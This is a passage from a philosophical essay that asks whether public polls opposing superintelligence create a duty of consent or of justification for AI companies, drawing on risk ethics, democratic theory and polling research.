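He also thought that people sometimes deserve compensation for being forbidden to take risks. A person with epilepsy who may not drive loses something that most people rely on, so those who are safer as a result should compensate him. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people is owed nothing. On this view, a company would have little claim to compensation for a ban on building superintelligence, because building it is not an ordinary part of anyone's life. Patients who lose a possible cure have a stronger complaint, although nobody has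 forbidden them to do anything.

Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts instead from a proposed right of every person not to be exposed to risk by others, and then looks for conditions under which other considerations override that right. Hansson concludes that exposure is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another in the same way and nearly all of them are better off than they would be without roads.

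Superintelligence does badly on fairness because a handful of companies would impose the risk, and nobody else could impose a comparable risk on them. It is harder to say whether it would work to everyone's advantage. If it cured most diseases and the companies shared the cures, an ordinary person might gain much more from it than from roads. But she would benefit only if she survived, and her share would depend on decisions that others had not yet made.

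A stricter reader might insist on actual permission, as in medicine. Informed consent lets one patient veto a treatment even against the wishes of many others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Lotte Asveld compared consent in medicine and technology in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (2006). She called scale one of the most prominent differences between the two but left it out of her comparison, and for superintelligence that difference matters most. A patient who refuses surgery leaves everyone else free to have it. If each of eight billion people had a veto over superintelligence, one objector could stop it even if everyone else wanted it and the danger was slight.

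An individual veto may count less against a ban on superintelligence than against building it. People who hope for a cure never agreed to do without it, but a legislature that bans superintelligence leaves them with the diseases they already had, while a company that builds it exposes people to a new danger. Many philosophers think that creating a danger needs more justification than failing to remove one. Someone who cares only about the number of lives lost will reject that distinction, and on that view a universal veto would make either choice wrong.

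In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thinks consent is the most promising justification for decisions that impose risks on a whole population, but that no one can get actual consent from so many people. He therefore turns to other kinds of consent and what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models, and the more a model can justify, the more controversial it is.

This would make polls only indirect evidence, because the reasonable person's answer would matter rather than the average respondent's. The 2025 survey makes it hard for a company to argue that any reasonable person would accept a small risk for an end to disease. Most respondents had just considered the benefits and still objected to development on present terms, so the company would have to say that about two thirds of adults are unreasonable.

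It is also odd to use imaginary consent against people who have actually said no. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. If a surgeon thinks a conscious patient would agree to an operation if she were more sensible, he still has to ask her. Appeals to what people would accept make more sense when nobody can ask them, and pollsters have shown that people can be asked about superintelligence.

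Hansson also objects that treating consent as a model for public decisions directs attention to whether people accept a finished proposal, when they might have wanted a say in shaping it. A simple count of consents and refusals would miss the conditional supporters' wish for different terms.

### When a refusal has no moral force

Some refusals don't change what others may do. In an example from David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), a flight attendant organises the uninjured passengers to help the injured after a plane crash, and a passenger called Joe refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that Joe has no right to refuse, so his refusal is void and he still has to follow her instructions. Estlund calls this normative consent, meaning that a person comes under an authority because it would have been wrong not to consent to it.

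An advocate of superintelligence could similarly argue that if building it would save hundreds of millions of lives and the danger is slight, the public may be behaving like Joe. But this assumes the danger is slight, which is what the two sides disagree about. Even the industry doesn't seem sure, since Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. It would be strange to call the public's refusal wrongful when it agrees with those leaders.

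Estlund's example also concerns taking orders, which is different from being exposed to bodily harm. A man may be wrong to refuse to give blood to a dying child, but doctors may not strap him down and take it. If such a refusal binds others even when it is selfish, then people who refuse a risk to their lives still have a claim against the company even if they have misjudged the benefits.

The rest of Estlund's theory is less helpful to the companies. He denies that knowing best gives anyone authority over others. To an expert who claims it does, he imagines the obvious reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious points of view don't qualify, but objections from reasonable people count even if those people are mistaken. An AI researcher might therefore know far more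 about superintelligence than any respondent and still have no right to decide for them.

The 34% who asked for proof of safety would be hard to disqualify. The 30% who said "never" are easier to disqualify, because they would refuse even a superintelligence that scientists had shown to be safe. But they could have decent reasons. Some may doubt that anyone could prove safety, and others may not want to live in a world where machines make all the important discoveries. Estlund's test would let their view count even if it were unusual or badly informed, as long as it was not unreasonable.

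### The case for going ahead

People who want to build superintelligence can reply that inventors have almost never asked the public first. Nobody held a referendum on railways, electricity or the internet, and a rule requiring permission might have stopped all of them. But in most of these cases the early harm was local, and the public could respond to it. Governments required railway signals and car seat belts after people had died. Nobody would be left to make such corrections after an extinction, so these precedents offer little guidance for that risk.

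The public has been asked about risky research at least once. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT that combined DNA from different organisms, because residents feared that new microbes might escape. The council appointed a board of residents, most of whom had no scientific training, to study the question. The board heard from scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards, and the city adopted rules along those lines in early 1977. The public had consented with conditions, and the laboratories were able to work under them after a delay of months. However, consulting a city is much easier than consulting the whole world, and the board had a specific set of experiments to judge.

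The cost of delay is a more serious objection. About 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Suppose that *N* people are alive, *d* of them die each year, superintelligence would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, and waiting *T* years lowers the chance of extinction by *r*. Waiting then saves more lives than it costs if

r × N > T × d × s

If, for example, superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths from the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean 10 years × 60 million deaths a year × 0.5 = 300 million more deaths. To prevent at least as many expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 300 million / 8.2 billion, or about 3.7 percentage points. Hubinger would probably think a well-used decade could achieve this, but someone who puts the whole risk at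 1% would think it impossible.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make waiting look better. It also treats the death of a 90-year-old like that of a child, and it doesn't determine who should decide. If a surgeon calculates that an operation would probably lengthen a patient's life, he has a good reason to recommend it, but the calculation doesn't give him permission to perform it.

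Another reply is that elected governments already have the authority to decide and have let companies proceed. Congress has neither banned nor licensed advanced AI, and Ortutay and Sanders write that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. In a free country, people may do what the law doesn't forbid. On this view, the public has had its say by electing the people who chose not to act, and a poll can't overrule them.

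This is right about the law but less convincing as an answer to the argument from refusal. Legislators may have done nothing because they approved, were busy or could not agree, and only approval would resemble a decision on the public's behalf. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though an elected president can legitimately do unpopular things. More importantly, American voters can authorise their government to risk American lives, but they can't authorise anyone to risk lives in Nigeria or India.

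Finally, a company can say that a poll places no obligation on it because respondents didn't know they were deciding anything, and that seems correct. The closest comparison is a refusal heard second-hand. Suppose a man wants to park his removal van on his neighbour's drive, and a friend tells him she has said she would hate it. She wasn't speaking to him, so she hasn't exactly refused him. But he can no longer claim he assumed she wouldn't mind, and if he respects her at all, he will ask before he parks.

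### Whether a poll is a way for the public to speak

George Gallup thought polls let the public answer for itself between elections. In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), he and Saul Forbes Rae argued that without polls, politicians have to guess what people want by listening to letter writers, newspapers and lobbyists, who all claim to speak for more people than they do. Polls would show that these claims were exaggerated. This argument suits AI policy well, because companies can afford years of lobbying that a worried truck driver can't.

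The political scientist Sidney Verba made a more careful version of the argument in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). People with money, education and spare time vote more, write more letters and donate more, so legislators hear from them out of proportion to their numbers. A good random sample gives the poor and the busy the same chance of being heard as everyone else. Respondents don't have to organise or even take an interest, because the pollster comes to them. In that respect a survey represents people more equally than an election does.

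Verba's argument applies less well to opt-in panels, since people have to sign up for them. Even a random sample can miss some people's opinions. In *Silent Voices* (2004), Adam Berinsky showed that on some subjects the people who answer "don't know" would have leaned one way, so leaving them out shifts the result. On welfare, they tended to be poorer people who would have favoured more generous policies. The 2023 figure of 62.9% support for banning smarter-than-human AI excludes everyone without an opinion, and nobody knows which way they would have leaned.

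In a lecture called *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, published in 1973, Pierre Bourdieu argued that pollsters wrongly assume that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree about which questions deserve an answer. He said that the questions come from whoever pays for the survey, and that many respondents had never considered them. In his view, pollsters create public opinion by adding up the answers and then claim to have discovered it.

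Much of the polling on superintelligence fits his description. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute, which all campaign on AI, paid for some of the most quoted results. Others then repeat the numbers without the questions. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls by a consumer advocacy group, lists a 2023 finding that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down. This appears to come from an AI Policy Institute question that did not let people say they were content with the present pace. The memo also cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll from which a speechwriter could quote either the 66% who agreed that AI development needs to slow down or the 76% who felt that people need to keep up with its advancement.

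Bourdieu's objection can be tested by looking at which results a pollster can produce. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute could have reported a majority for or against a ban, depending on the alternative it offered. But no regulation got only 17% when the alternative was a ban and 8% when it was safety standards. If pollsters were simply manufacturing opinion, a sponsor should be able to get a majority for letting companies do as they like, and none of the surveys described here has come close. Companies could pay for such a survey, and the wording they had to use would be informative.

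Benjamin Ginsberg worries in *The Captive Public* (1986) that polls usually make public opinion milder and easier for governments to manage. Before polling, people who wanted to be heard had to march, strike, petition or riot, in groups and on subjects they chose. Politicians paid attention because these groups could cause trouble. A pollster asks individuals about a subject they would never have raised, requires little effort from them, and mixes the few who care intensely with the many who hardly care at all.

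The superintelligence campaign partly illustrates Ginsberg's point. The tens of thousands who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for a prohibition, whereas half of the adults in the 2025 survey would accept the technology on some terms. A legislator who prefers the poll to the petition gets a more moderate and representative answer, from people less likely to hold it against him if he ignores it. But Ginsberg expected polls to help those in power, and in this case campaigners have mostly used them to put a subject on the agenda that few people were marching about.

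Gallup and Ginsberg may both be right, because they value different things. Polls are good at showing how common a view is, and protests at showing that some people will make sacrifices for it. There have been both polls and protests about data centres, but so far mostly polls about superintelligence.

### Following opinion or judgement

Suppose a legislator accepts that most of her voters object to building superintelligence on present terms. People have long disagreed about whether she should vote accordingly. On the delegate view, she should vote as they would in her place. On the trustee view, they chose her to use her own judgement on their behalf.

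Edmund Burke defended the trustee view in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He told them that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up in favour of their opinion. He thought it made no sense for people hundreds of miles away to settle a question before anyone had debated it. Bristol's voters tired of him, and he withdrew from the 1780 election when he saw that he would lose.

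His argument suits a technical subject that few voters have studied. A senator can question scientists, read classified reports about Chinese AI and amend a bill line by line, and survey respondents can do none of this. A senator who took the delegate view would also struggle to know what to do. The public clearly opposes leaving things as they are, but it gives no clear instruction about what to do instead, since it supports the Sanders-Casar bill, prefers safety standards to a ban, and wants AI kept under human control without holding back innovation.

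Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argued that each view captures half of what representing someone means. She thought a representative who only carries out instructions is a tool, while ignoring people's wishes altogether amounts to ruling them. Pitkin concluded that representatives should use their own judgement to act in their constituents' interest, but should not normally conflict with what those constituents want. When they do, they need a good explanation of why what the constituents want is not in the constituents' interest.

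A legislator who wants to leave companies free to build superintelligence could meet that standard by explaining, for example, that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful country, and then defending that claim at the next election. A company's chief executive could not, because Burke's defence of independent judgement assumes that people chose the person exercising it and can remove him. The public did not choose the leaders of AI companies and can't remove them, so an executive who overrides public opinion on the grounds that he knows better is claiming a trustee's freedom without having been appointed as one. Trust in these leaders is also low. In September 2026, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% said they had a lot.

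### Whether polls shift the burden of justification

Pitkin's standard suggests a more modest use for the polls. Perhaps a majority's objection can't forbid a project, but obliges those who want to go ahead with it to justify it. They would have to show that the project is safe enough, or that the objectors are wrong to mind, whereas without the objection they could wait for critics to show that it was dangerous.

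One difficulty is that developers may already have had the burden of justification. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette distinguishes between rejecting a safe new technology, which harms the producer, and accepting a dangerous one, which harms the public. When nobody knows which mistake is more likely, she argues, protecting the public should come first, and anyone who wants to put producers first has to make the case. She doesn't need a poll to reach that conclusion, and neither does Hansson, since for him exposing people to a risk always requires a justification.

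Polls still take away the justification that people are content with what the companies are doing. Silence can look like acceptance, especially when hundreds of millions of people use a company's products. After the 2025 survey, nobody can reasonably treat the use of a chatbot as a sign that Americans accept superintelligence. Polls also show what kind of justification objectors would listen to. In June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. People's tendency to agree with survey statements will have inflated the 82%, but the evidence of a real majority is much stronger here than it is for a ban.

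The principle needs limits, because majorities object to many things that are none of their business. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. Couples who married anyway did not have to justify themselves to everyone else, since they were not exposing anyone to harm. So an unpopular act needs a justification only if it puts the objectors, or other people, at serious risk. Building superintelligence meets that condition if the danger is at all likely, so the argument from polls still depends on the argument about risk.

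Genetically modified food is another test of the principle. In surveys that Pew published in 2015, 37% of American adults said that such food was generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists in a large professional association. Producers had put people at some possible risk against their wishes, so they owed the public evidence that the food was safe. Once they had supplied it and most scientists found it convincing, it seems wrong to say that they had to stop until the public agreed. A burden of justification is therefore weaker than a veto, because a company can meet it without changing people's minds. AI companies can't yet claim to have met it in this way, since specialists in their field are divided over whether to build superintelligence soon.

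The same reasoning applies to those who want a permanent ban. They would deprive people of possible cures, and two thirds of likely voters in June preferred safety standards even to a temporary ban. Sanders and Casar therefore owe the public an explanation of why standards would not be enough and why the ban should have no end date. Their burden seems lighter, because a later Congress could repeal a mistaken ban, while nobody may be able to undo a mistaken superintelligence. But repeal would not bring back people who died waiting for cures, so both mistakes could do irreversible harm, and they differ only in how much.

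The idea's greatest weakness is that nobody is in charge of enforcing it. In a criminal trial, the court acquits the defendant if the prosecution fails to meet its burden of proof, but an AI company that fails to justify itself can declare that it has answered its critics and carry on. The burden has an effect only if a body that the public accepts can reject the company's justification. The respondents in 2025 would have given that job to international scientific organisations or national regulators, but neither can currently stop a company from building superintelligence on the grounds that its case for safety is too weak.
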